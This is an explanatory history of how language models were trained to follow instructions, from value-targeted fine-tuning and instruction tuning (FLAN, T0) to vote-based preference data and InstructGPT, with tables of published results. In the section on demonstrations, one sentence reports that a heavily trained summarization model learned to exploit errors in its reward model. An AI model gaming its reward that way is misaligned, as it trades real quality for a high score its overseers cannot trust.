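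Seventy of the questions were on general subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten were on subjects GPT-3 had handled badly. A professional writer wrote the answers, which ran from 40 to 340 words. The writer answered the question of what makes a person beautiful by saying that beauty is highly subjective and varies between cultures and generations.

Human raters then scored answers to 40 new questions by how well they matched the written positions, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the originals at every size from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the largest models improved most. Their answers were also less toxic, and the largest model went from the highest average toxicity of all to the lowest.

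Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Those models' toxicity scores fell between the other two groups', so good writing alone didn't explain the result. The models also didn't just memorize answers, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close match among the 80 training examples. The researchers suspected that GPT-3 was drawing on similar text from its pretraining, an idea that LIMA, a 2023 project, tested with 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning did little harm to the largest model's other abilities, with scores within 1 percentage point of the original's on 12 of 18 tests and within 3 points on the rest.

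The tests covered only sensitive subjects, however, and the raters scored agreement with positions that the researchers had chosen. Different stereotypes also replaced some of the old ones. In one test, the word that the largest model most distinctively associated with Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual".

*The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) objects that this method takes a lot of labor, time and money. That seems harsh, since the method used only 80 answers, while Stiennon and colleagues had collected 64,832 comparisons. But the positions reflected a US point of view, and Solaiman and Dennison themselves thought it would be difficult to create a separate dataset for each of the many cultures that language models affect.

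### The motive for instruction tuning

Researchers developed instruction tuning in 2021 mainly so that models could perform unfamiliar tasks from a description alone, without the solved examples that GPT-3 usually needed. Making models safer was not their main goal.

In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) observed that people hired online can do a new task after reading the instructions, and asked whether a model could learn to do this too. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google noted that GPT-3 did much worse without examples on tasks such as reading comprehension, and hoped that fixing this would make language models useful to more people. They left the use of fine-tuning to reduce bias for future work, citing Solaiman and Dennison, and warned that labeled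 datasets can pass on their own biases.

Radford and colleagues had speculated that GPT-2 picked up tasks from web pages that happened to contain them. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) wanted to know whether training on tasks deliberately would let a much smaller model do as well. They also hoped to reduce models' sensitivity to the wording of a prompt, which Zhao and colleagues had measured in GPT-3.

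### Turning a dataset into instructions

Researchers already had hundreds of labeled datasets, but most were in a form that no user would type. In a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, an entry might pair "Every shop in town closed at noon" with "The town's bakery closed at noon" and give the label 0, which means that the second sentence follows from the first. A label of 1 means that the second sentence may or may not be true, and 2 means that it contradicts the first.

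Sanh and colleagues used templates to convert such entries into demonstrations. One template reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" and turns the labels 0, 1 and 2 into "yes", "maybe" and "no". A program puts the entry's two sentences in the gaps, and if the label is 0, the model trains to answer "yes". One template can turn 30,000 entries into 30,000 demonstrations without anyone writing an answer.

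Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a movie review instead of asking whether a review was positive. Sanh and colleagues invited other researchers to contribute, and 36 people wrote templates in deliberately varied styles. One template has a website administrator ask whether two questions mean the same thing and can be merged.

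Mishra and colleagues instead reused the instructions that dataset creators had given to the workers they hired. These instructions were longer and included definitions, warnings, and examples of good and bad answers. The researchers divided them into 61 small tasks with 193,000 examples and called the collection Natural Instructions.

The instructions themselves mattered. Wei and colleagues also trained one model on input-output pairs without instructions, such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court.", and another on pairs labeled with the name of the dataset. Both did substantially worse on new tasks than the model trained on requests like "Please translate this sentence to French". Mishra and colleagues found that training on more tasks helped with new ones only if the model saw the instructions.

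### Testing on unfamiliar tasks

All three groups tested their models on tasks held back from training. For their FLAN models, Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into 12 types of task and trained a separate model for each type they tested, without any datasets of that type. When they tested whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another, they also left out paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are similar.

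Sanh and colleagues trained their main model, T0, and kept four types of task out of its training: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, working out who a pronoun refers to, choosing the right ending for a passage, and telling apart the meanings of a word.

The main test for Natural Instructions was easier. Mishra and colleagues held back 12 individual tasks, two from each of six categories, so the model had trained on related tasks. They used BART, a model with 140 million parameters, and measured its output with a version of ROUGE. BART scored 32 with instructions and 13 without. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, scored 24.

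BART's lead over GPT-3 disappeared in two other tests. When Mishra and colleagues removed the examples of bad answers from the instructions, GPT-3's score rose to 44 and BART's only to 35. When they held back every task that involved writing questions, BART scored 17 and GPT-3 scored 33. They used the "davinci-instruct" version of GPT-3, which may also have had some training on instructions already. BART's own improvement is better evidence for the method, though its score remained far below the average of 66 for models trained on each task separately.

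### How FLAN and T0 compared with GPT-3

FLAN had 137 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-3. With no examples in either model's prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On 10 datasets, it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given examples. These counts use the FLAN template that worked best on a separate set of data. T0 had only 11 billion parameters and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets. That count uses T0's median score across all its templates, which is a stricter comparison than using the best template.

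Wei and colleagues also tested LaMDA-PT, the base model from which they made FLAN. These are some of their results, with FLAN's scores averaged over templates. Translation scores are in BLEU, and the last row gives the percentage of correct answers on one part of ANLI, a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another:

| Task | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, with examples | FLAN, no examples | GPT-3, no examples |
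|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 21.2 |
| German to English | 20.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 | 27.2 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 14.1 |
| ANLI, second part | 39.9 | 37.5 | 43.9 | 35.4 |

FLAN's base model could translate French after seeing five examples. FLAN did about as well without any, even though it had not trained on translation, so instruction tuning seems mainly to have made an existing ability easier to use. But on ANLI, where guessing would score 33.3%, examples didn't help the base model and instruction tuning did, so instruction tuning may do more than replace examples.

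Instruction tuning helped little on tasks that already looked like pretraining, in which the answer was the natural continuation of the text. On seven tasks that mostly involved completing a sentence or passage, FLAN beat its base model on only three. T0's accuracy at choosing the right ending for a passage rose from 34% to 58% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt. These results support the idea that base models had trouble with requests because requests don't look like web text.

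Training on more varied prompts made T0 more reliable. Using about six templates per dataset instead of one raised its median score on 8 of the 11 test datasets and made its scores vary less with the prompt's wording on 7. Sanh and colleagues also gave GPT-3 ten differently worded prompts for one yes-or-no task, and it did little better than chance on nine of them.

### Why it hurt some small models

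Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with models of five sizes. Instruction tuning improved performance on new tasks for the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but reduced it for those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. The researchers suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity, whereas a large model would have enough left to learn to follow instructions in general.

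T0 casts doubt on whether instruction tuning generally fails on small models, as it did in FLAN, because Sanh and colleagues saw improvements in a model with only 3 billion parameters. They suggested that the results might differ because T0's templates were more varied and its base model was pretrained to fill in missing words, which often works better than next-word prediction before fine-tuning. Neither group tested these explanations, so FLAN's result shows only that instruction tuning could fail on small models of one design.

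### A cheap and stable method

Instruction tuning cost little because it reused labels that other researchers had already paid for. Instruction tuning FLAN took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores, or 320 core-days, and less than 2% as many steps as pretraining. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for a model with a twentieth as many parameters. The comparison is rough because the processors were different.

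Training on a fixed set of answers was also simpler to control. It required no reward model, so the language model couldn't learn to exploit errors in one, as Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily trained model did. A model trained on demonstrations can overfit to them or copy their mistakes, but the loss doesn't push it toward text unlike any of them.

### Tasks with one right answer

The free data was limited because researchers had built most of these datasets to compare models, which is easiest when each question has one answer that a program can check. Sanh and colleagues used accuracy for all 11 of their main test datasets. T0 didn't have to write an answer to multiple-choice questions, because the researchers calculated the probability it gave each option and took the highest. Mishra and colleagues excluded tasks from their main test if a program couldn't score the answers fairly reliably.

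The training data included translation, summarization and other writing tasks, but Wei et al. and Sanh et al. cut off every training answer at 256 tokens. That is roughly 200 words, shorter than some of Solaiman and Dennison's 80 answers. The data contained few examples from which a model could learn to plan an essay or give advice.

OpenAI's customers mostly wanted a model to write, brainstorm or chat. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's early instruction-following models. Writing new text, such as a story, accounted for 45.6% of the prompts, brainstorming for 11.2% and chat for 8.4%. Classification accounted for only 3.5%, and questions about a text the user supplied for 2.6%. These customers weren't typical of everyone who might use a language model, but the mismatch with the FLAN and T0 tasks is large. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the FLAN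 and T0 data, its labelers much preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the resulting models.

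## Reddit votes as preference data, 2020 to 2022

Comparisons suit open-ended requests, such as stories or advice, but hiring people to compare responses was expensive. Reddit users had already been comparing replies for years by voting on them. These votes rank responses to the same post, unlike the votes on links that were used to select pages for WebText. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Microsoft, Anthropic and Stanford turned votes on replies into training data.

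### Predicting which reply gets more votes

*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) aimed to make chatbot replies more engaging. Researchers often ranked a chatbot's candidate replies by perplexity, which favors the replies the model assigns the highest probability. Those replies can be bland, like "Me too!", which is a plausible answer to almost anything.

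The Microsoft team built 133 million pairs of replies, mostly from Reddit conversations from 2011 and 2012. Votes determined the better reply in about 41 million pairs, and other signals, such as how many people answered, determined it in the rest. A dull comment in a busy thread can get more votes than a good one in a quiet thread, and early comments tend to get more than late ones. The researchers therefore paired only replies to the same comment, posted within an hour of each other, and required a minimum gap in votes.

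They then tested several ways of guessing which of two replies had more votes:

| Method | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Perplexity of the reply | 48.8% |
| Length of the reply | 53.1% |
| Individual words in the reply | 57.1% |
| Model trained on votes | 68.3% |

The perplexity scores came from DialoGPT, a model pretrained on 147 million Reddit conversations. Although it had learned to predict what Reddit users write, its predictions were no better than chance at picking the replies other users liked. Stiennon and colleagues similarly found that year that a supervised model's probabilities for summaries failed to predict labelers' choices.

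Gao and colleagues also asked people to choose between machine-written replies in 1,000 pairs, with five judges per pair. A combination of their models trained on votes and reply counts agreed with the judges 62.9% of the time. Adding a classifier that recognized human-sounding replies raised this to 79.2%. The voting data contained only human replies, so it offered little help in spotting the mistakes machines make.

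### When comparisons beat imitation

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether learning from comparisons beats imitating good answers at all. For each of nine tasks, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the better answers alone and trained another as a reward model on pairs of better and worse answers. They then tested how well each model picked the better answer in new examples. For the imitation model, they counted the answer with the highest average log-probability per token as its pick.

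Reward models did much better on the three tasks that the researchers classed as ranked, where answers can be better or worse by degrees. One of these tasks used Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. The two methods did about equally well on six pass/fail tasks, such as judging whether a piece of Python code would pass its tests.

The researchers found this fairly intuitive. Any program that passes its tests is reasonable to imitate. A model trained to imitate summaries, however, copies the mediocre ones as well as the good ones, and keeping only the best leaves few to train on. A reward model can learn from a mediocre summary without treating it as ideal, because that summary may be better than one and worse than another.

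The division between the two types of task is slightly imprecise. The researchers counted HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, as a ranked task because its official answer is only the most sensible of several. They also noted that a study of math problems, a pass/fail task, had found a benefit from comparisons. Their own code models had trained on millions of Python files, which may have made imitation unusually hard to improve on.

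The experiment measured how well models chose between answers, not how well they wrote them. Askell and colleagues expected the two abilities to be correlated, because a reward model that recognizes good answers should be more useful for reinforcement learning.

### Training a reward model on votes first

If comparisons were worth having but expensive, a reward model might need fewer of them after practicing on free ones. Askell and colleagues called this preference model pretraining (PMP). After ordinary pretraining, the model trained on millions of found preferences and then on a small set of collected comparisons. They used three sources:

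| Source | Training pairs | Text treated as better |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | The answer with the higher score |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The comment with more upvotes |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The section after an editor undid suspected vandalism |

Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer sites, the best known of which is about programming. The researchers scored each answer there with a formula:

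score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted the answer

An answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest integer, plus 1 if the asker accepted it. Answers with negative vote totals scored −1. An accepted answer with 30 upvotes scored 6 (log₂(31) is about 4.95), and an unaccepted answer with 6 upvotes scored 3 (log₂(7) is about 2.81). The researchers could pair these two answers because their scores differed, but they couldn't pair unaccepted answers with 25 and 40 upvotes, which both scored 5. The logarithm made small gaps in upvotes matter less when both answers were popular.

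"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) used pairs of Reddit conversations that were identical except for the last comment. The pairs came from only about 50 communities judged to be good, including r/AskHistorians and r/personalfinance as well as the more lighthearted r/Showerthoughts. The paper describes no adjustment for when a comment was posted.

### Two changes that made it work

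Training directly on these pairs did not work well. The first change was to convert every ranked pair into two simpler ones. If answer A beat answer B, the reward model learned to score "GOOD:" followed by A above "BAD:" followed by A, and "BAD:" followed by B above "GOOD:" followed by B. The model now scored how well a label fitted a text and no longer had to place A and B on a common scale. On average, this raised accuracy on later tasks by 5 percentage points after training on 500 collected pairs, and by 2 points after 5,000.

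The likely reason is that learning one detailed ranking can interfere with learning a different one. A reward model that has learned to rank jokes above plain explanations has to unlearn this if the next labelers prefer explanations. To test this idea, the researchers had models learn an arbitrary order of 676 symbols after pretraining on scrambled versions of that order. Pretraining helped less as the scrambling increased, and past a certain point it did harm. Pretraining on only good and bad labels helped about as much as pretraining on a moderately scrambled order.

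The second change was to add the ordinary language modeling loss on the better text:

loss = log(1 + exp(r_worse − r_better)) − log p(better text)

The first term is the usual reward model loss, where r is the score of each text. With that term alone, PMP helped when there were very few collected comparisons but did worse than no PMP as their number grew. The second term alone made almost no difference, but the two together helped consistently. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained only to rank the pairs relied on superficial features such as length, and that also training it to predict the text made it learn more about the language.

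With both changes, PMP clearly improved accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters when they were fine-tuned on only 500 collected comparisons, but it didn't help smaller models. With 5,000 comparisons, large models still benefited, but less. These results are averages over summaries, HellaSwag and several tests of moral judgment.

That is good evidence that preferences found in existing data can reduce labeling work, but weaker evidence that votes measure quality. Wikipedia edits, which nobody had voted on, also helped, and some of the benefit may have come simply from training the models to score text. The paper tested only the reward models. Bai and colleagues used PMP to train an assistant the following year.

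### The Stanford timestamp rule

Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues made a public dataset with a stricter rule for interpreting votes. One comment counts as preferred to another only if it was posted later but has a higher score, according to the dataset's Hugging Face page, *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*. The dataset contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities where people ask for help with subjects such as cooking, law and engineering. It is based on a 2022 method and had been released by March 2023, when Stevens (2023) described it in *Predicting Helpful Responses*.

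Suppose a user asks how to separate raspberries into individual seeds, as someone in the dataset did. (The times and scores are invented.) At 9 a.m., one person suggests a sieve. At noon, another suggests an enzyme that breaks down the fruit. If the enzyme comment ends with 40 points and the sieve comment with 25, the dataset records a preference for the enzyme, because it scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. If the sieve comment had won, the pair would be useless, since its lead might be due only to its three-hour head start.

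(The page's list of selection criteria gives the rule backwards, and *Data Checklist* (2024) repeats the slip. The description of the data fields confirms that the preferred comment is the later one.)

The creators also required each post to have at least 10 points and each comment at least 2. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on this dataset and on Anthropic's comparisons, predicted the preferred comment in 72.8% of test pairs.

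The rule removes the advantage of answering early, but other advantages remain. Someone who answers at noon can read the 9 a.m. answer and improve on it, which is fair. A less fair advantage arises because Reddit shows users the current score before they vote, and a high score attracts more upvotes. The creators warn that people voting independently might have chosen differently.

### WebGPT against the top-voted answer

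OpenAI used Reddit's highest-voted answers differently, as a standard for its model to beat. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to look things up in a text-only web browser and write answers with references. Most of the questions came from r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers trained the model on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons of the model's answers, without using Reddit votes.

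WebGPT's best model wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one scored highest by a reward model trained on human comparisons. People preferred its answers over the most upvoted Reddit answers 69% of the time, and over answers written by human demonstrators 56% of the time. They also preferred its answers 68% of the time over those of a version trained only on demonstrations, which gives a better idea of how much the comparisons contributed.

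For the Reddit test, Nakano and colleagues removed the model's references, hired new contractors and gave them only brief instructions, so that their judgments would be more like those of ordinary readers. They still trusted this result less than the comparison with their demonstrators' answers. The contractors could often have told from the style which answer came from Reddit, and they could not easily check the facts without references. Many questions on r/explainlikeimfive also attract only a few careless answers, so the top one isn't necessarily good.

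Even so, the result counts against training an assistant on top-voted answers alone, since a model that imitated them perfectly would have won only half of these comparisons. Part of WebGPT's lead must come from its ability to search the web, and the test can't separate that from the effect of better training data.

### What a vote on a reply measures

According to *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), Stack Exchange answers with higher scores appear nearer the top of the page, where more people see them. An early lead in score can therefore sustain itself.

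*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on stories from r/WritingPrompts, where users write fiction in response to a prompt. A reward model trained on 395,000 pairs that ignored posting times reached about 65% accuracy. One trained on pairs that followed the timestamp rule reached 70% but usually favored the longer story. Both did worse than a model trained on only 43,827 pairs that were also balanced for length. The results suggest that careful selection matters more than quantity, although the last model had an advantage because the test pairs had been filtered in the same way.

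Reddit users often vote for whatever entertains them. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) observed that witty, sarcastic comments quite often get more votes than serious, informative ones. To collect demonstrations for training an assistant, they selected Stack Exchange answers automatically but picked Reddit examples by hand. Strict moderation doesn't necessarily change what users enjoy. *ValueScope* (2024) found a stronger preference for humorous comments in the tightly moderated r/askscience than in two related communities, one of which exists to make fun of it.

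Users who ask a question often can't tell whether the answer is right, and neither can many voters. According to *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024), moderators of r/AskHistorians told interviewers that visitors mostly upvote comments that are attractive and fit their biases, while more accurate comments get fewer votes. Anthropic and the Stanford team both included r/AskHistorians in their data. It is among the better sources because its moderators expect citations, but they enforce this by removing comments and can't control the votes on the rest.

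A reward model trained on votes in the Stanford dataset's cooking community does poorly on its car repair community. This is partly due to subject matter, but communities also reward different kinds of writing. Rudeness may have little effect on votes. Across 100 communities, *The Language of Approval* (2025) found that a rise in a post's toxicity score reduced its odds of reaching the top quarter by only about 5%.

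Reddit users were voting on each other's comments, not a language model's answers, so they had little occasion to mark down an invented reference or a reply that repeats itself for three paragraphs. Askell and colleagues tried replacing the less popular Reddit comment in each pair with text from a model. PMP on these pairs helped more on HellaSwag and somewhat more on summaries, both of which contain machine-written text. But this method assumes that the human comment is always better, so it teaches nothing about which of two model outputs to prefer.

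Votes still predict something about what readers like. Fein and colleagues found that a reward model trained on votes for human-written stories also tended to match people's judgments of stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Fiction is a favorable case, though, because a reader's enjoyment reflects much of what matters about a story, while a reader can enjoy a medical answer that is wrong.

### Tests of vote-based training

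A direct test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one on votes and the other on instructions, and compare them. No such experiment seems to have been published, though two later studies come close.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train copies of Tülu 2, an instruction-tuned model with 13 billion parameters, on different preference datasets. They then averaged each copy's results on 11 tests. Some of their results appear below, along with the scores for coding and truthfulness. SHP-2 is a larger version of the Stanford dataset.

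| Further training | Source of preferences | Coding | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.1 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | Reddit votes | 40.3 | 62.2 | 56.9 |
| Stack Exchange | Votes | 39.6 | 67.4 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's labelers | 43.6 | 65.6 | 58.1 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | Visitors to a chatbot comparison site | 37.7 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| UltraFeedback | An AI model | 45.9 | 69.3 | 61.0 |

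Training on Reddit votes barely changed the model's average score, because better truthfulness offset worse coding. Stack Exchange votes did nearly as well as Anthropic's collected comparisons, but only with far more data. When the researchers cut both datasets to about 61,000 pairs, Stack Exchange scored 56.7, no better than instruction tuning alone, and Anthropic's data scored 57.8. Chatbot Arena asks people directly for comparisons, but training on them made the model much worse, mainly on safety.

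This experiment shows what votes add to instruction tuning but does not test whether they could replace it. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the preferred comments from the Stanford dataset, as if these were demonstrations, and then used DPO on the pairs. An AI judge compared the models' answers with reference answers to requests for help. All three models did worse after training on the Reddit data than before it. They improved steadily with more data from HelpSteer3, in which annotators followed guidelines to compare an assistant's responses.

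The researchers suggested three causes for the gap: Reddit users upvote comments for reasons other than helpfulness, forum comments don't sound like an assistant's answers, and the models trained on this data varied a lot in how much they wrote. They tested simple fixes by keeping only four question-and-answer communities, one pair per post, and pairs in which one comment had more than twice the other's score, but the gap remained.

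Their budget calculations valued every human comparison at $1.30, including those from Reddit, and their helpfulness tests used at most 10,000 human comparisons. Both choices put votes at a disadvantage, because the main advantage of votes is that they are free and plentiful. PMP used hundreds of times as many pairs, then trained on collected comparisons. Still, these results offer little evidence that votes alone could have turned a base model into a good assistant.

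### Votes as a supplement

PMP had treated votes as a supplement from the start, using them to prepare a reward model for better data. Votes became less valuable as collected comparisons became more plentiful. Developers who paid labelers could ask for exactly the judgments they wanted, such as whether an answer was safe. Unlike an archive of old Reddit threads, labelers could also provide new comparisons whenever the model changed, as they had for Christiano and colleagues' game-playing agents.

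Researchers found better ways to use existing votes. *VPO* (2024) takes into account how many votes each comment received, so a lead of 500 to 10 need not count the same as one of 12 to 10. Zhou and colleagues used votes to find demonstrations, taking the top answers to popular Stack Exchange questions and removing any that were too short, too long or written in the first person. These answers supplied 400 of their 1,000 training examples.

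In 2025 and 2026, one of the two main uses of votes was as part of a mixture of training data, particularly for creative writing. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 60,000 comparisons, which included *LitBench*'s story votes, data on code, math and safety, and 12,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons with explanations written by people. *LitBench*'s reward models agreed with Reddit voters 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model in that test, so training on votes could still teach a model something that a strong model of early 2025 hadn't learned.

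Researchers also use the Stanford dataset as a benchmark. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) tests an alignment method on 1,000 examples from it, alongside Anthropic's comparisons. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses four of the dataset's communities and measures success with a reward model trained partly on the same dataset. A good result on this benchmark means that a method produces answers similar to those Reddit users upvoted, which may not be better answers.

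*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) extends the idea from votes to citations, which it treats as a research community's judgment. Its reward model learns to predict, from titles and abstracts, which of two papers has more citations relative to its peers. The reward model then helps train another model to propose research ideas. Citing a paper probably takes more thought than upvoting a post, but citations also depend on how many people have seen the work.

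## InstructGPT and ChatGPT, 2022

Reddit votes were free, but they ranked what people had written to each other. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic trained general assistants on comparisons they had paid people to make between a model's own answers to many kinds of request. OpenAI made its assistant, InstructGPT, by training GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. It made InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022, and it trained ChatGPT, released that November, in much the same way.

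### Prompts from customers

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let other programs send text to the model and receive its output. Customers could also type prompts into a web page called the Playground. In early 2021 OpenAI added a model to the Playground that it had trained to follow instructions, using only demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from people using this model, who saw a notice that OpenAI might use their text to train later models. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from any one customer and removed personal information. They tested the finished models on prompts from customers whose text they hadn't used in training.

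About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the models' outputs:

| Stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Most of the rankings therefore concerned real requests, but only about one in nine demonstrations did. The researchers also made several training prompts from a single contractor-written instruction by combining it with different sets of solved examples. The answers were short, and half of those to contractors' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, about the length of a sentence.

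### From rankings to a reward model

A contractor who ranked four answers to a prompt supplied 6 pairwise comparisons, and one who ranked nine supplied 36. These comparisons overlap because each answer appears in several of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

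OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for every size of InstructGPT. A version with 175 billion parameters could predict labelers' rankings slightly better, but its training was less stable, and reinforcement learning with it would have required much more compute.

In the last stage, the language model wrote about 256,000 responses, or roughly eight per prompt, and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) used the scores to adjust the language model. PPO limits how much the model can change in one update. Stiennon and colleagues had used the same algorithm to train their summarization model.

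### The alignment tax

The first models trained this way did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, meaning ability that a model loses when developers train it to behave as people want. Ouyang and colleagues reduced it by adding a third term to the usual RLHF objective:

maximize: average r(x, y) − β × KL(trained model ‖ SFT model) + γ × average log p(pretraining text)

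The new term is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, so maximizing it keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. In 2017, Paulus and colleagues kept the word-prediction loss in their objective for a similar reason. The researchers set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight samples from GPT-3's pretraining data for every response the model wrote.

These are scores for the models with 175 billion parameters, with no solved examples in the prompt. The two reading tests measure how far the model's answer overlaps with the correct one:

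| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Adding pretraining text recovered most of the performance lost during reinforcement learning on SQuAD and translation. It recovered little on DROP, where most of the loss had already occurred during supervised fine-tuning. The losses also shrank when the prompt contained solved examples. InstructGPT then scored 69.9 on SQuAD, level with GPT-3, and 33.3 on DROP, against GPT-3's 35.3. Fine-tuning may have changed how the models phrased their answers more than their ability to work them out.

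The researchers also tested a stronger KL penalty on their smallest model, since the penalty, too, holds a model near its starting point. Even at 100 times the usual strength, it didn't restore the scores, and the model earned much less reward.

### What each stage cost

Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day if it performs a quadrillion operations per second.

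| Training of the largest model | Petaflop/s-days | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RLHF with pretraining text | 60 | 1.6% |

RLHF took about 12 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, but both took little compared with pretraining. The researchers did not say how much the contractors were paid, but they wrote that data collection and all training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

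In OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, Lowe and Leike suggested that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts. They reasoned that a model can't learn much that is new from less than 2% of the computing and data used in pretraining.

### Which answers labelers preferred

Labelers liked answers from the models trained with RLHF best, followed by GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions, and GPT-3 without that prompt. In direct comparisons, they chose the largest InstructGPT model's answers 85% of the time against GPT-3 and 71% of the time against prompted GPT-3. They even preferred answers from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

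Prompted GPT-3 might have done better with more work on the prompt. Two researchers competed to write it, each spending an hour trying out ideas, and OpenAI used the prompt that led to the highest reward model score. Anthropic had used a much more elaborate prompt containing 14 sample conversations, but OpenAI didn't test one like that.

The test prompts could have favored InstructGPT, because people had written them for an earlier model of the same kind. So the researchers also tested the models on prompts that customers had sent to ordinary GPT-3. The results were similar, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than on the first set.

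The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is the most relevant for judging reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time. But InstructGPT's training also used rankings of answers to 26,584 customer prompts, while the supervised model was trained on demonstrations for only 1,430 such prompts. As with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, nobody tested whether good demonstrations would have worked as well if labelers had spent the same hours writing them.

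### Why the FLAN and T0 data did worse

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, the two collections of older datasets rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-trained model 78% of the time and to the T0-trained model 79% of the time. The FLAN and T0 models did about as well as prompted GPT-3.

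The researchers gave two reasons. First, most of these datasets cover easily scored tasks, while about 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Second, public datasets rarely contain as wide a range of requests as real users send.

The first explanation fits another of their results. The model fine-tuned on OpenAI's own 13,000 demonstrations beat the FLAN-trained model about 70% of the time, even though FLAN supplied many times more examples. Neither model had gone through reinforcement learning, so choosing suitable demonstrations made about as much difference as adding RLHF did. These results apply to OpenAI's customers, though, and someone who mainly wanted to classify reviews might have ranked the models differently.

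### How far it fixed the original faults

InstructGPT was much better than GPT-3 at answering requests. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike returned to the example of asking a model to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 tended to continue the prompt with other things to explain, while InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see. InstructGPT also followed explicit limits more often, such as a request to answer in two paragraphs.

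InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarizing a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3 models.

When people judged answers to TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues called InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. An automatic scorer showed a larger gain, rating 25% of GPT-3's answers and 69% of InstructGPT's as both true and informative. Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's creators, pointed out that the automatic scores exaggerated the improvement.

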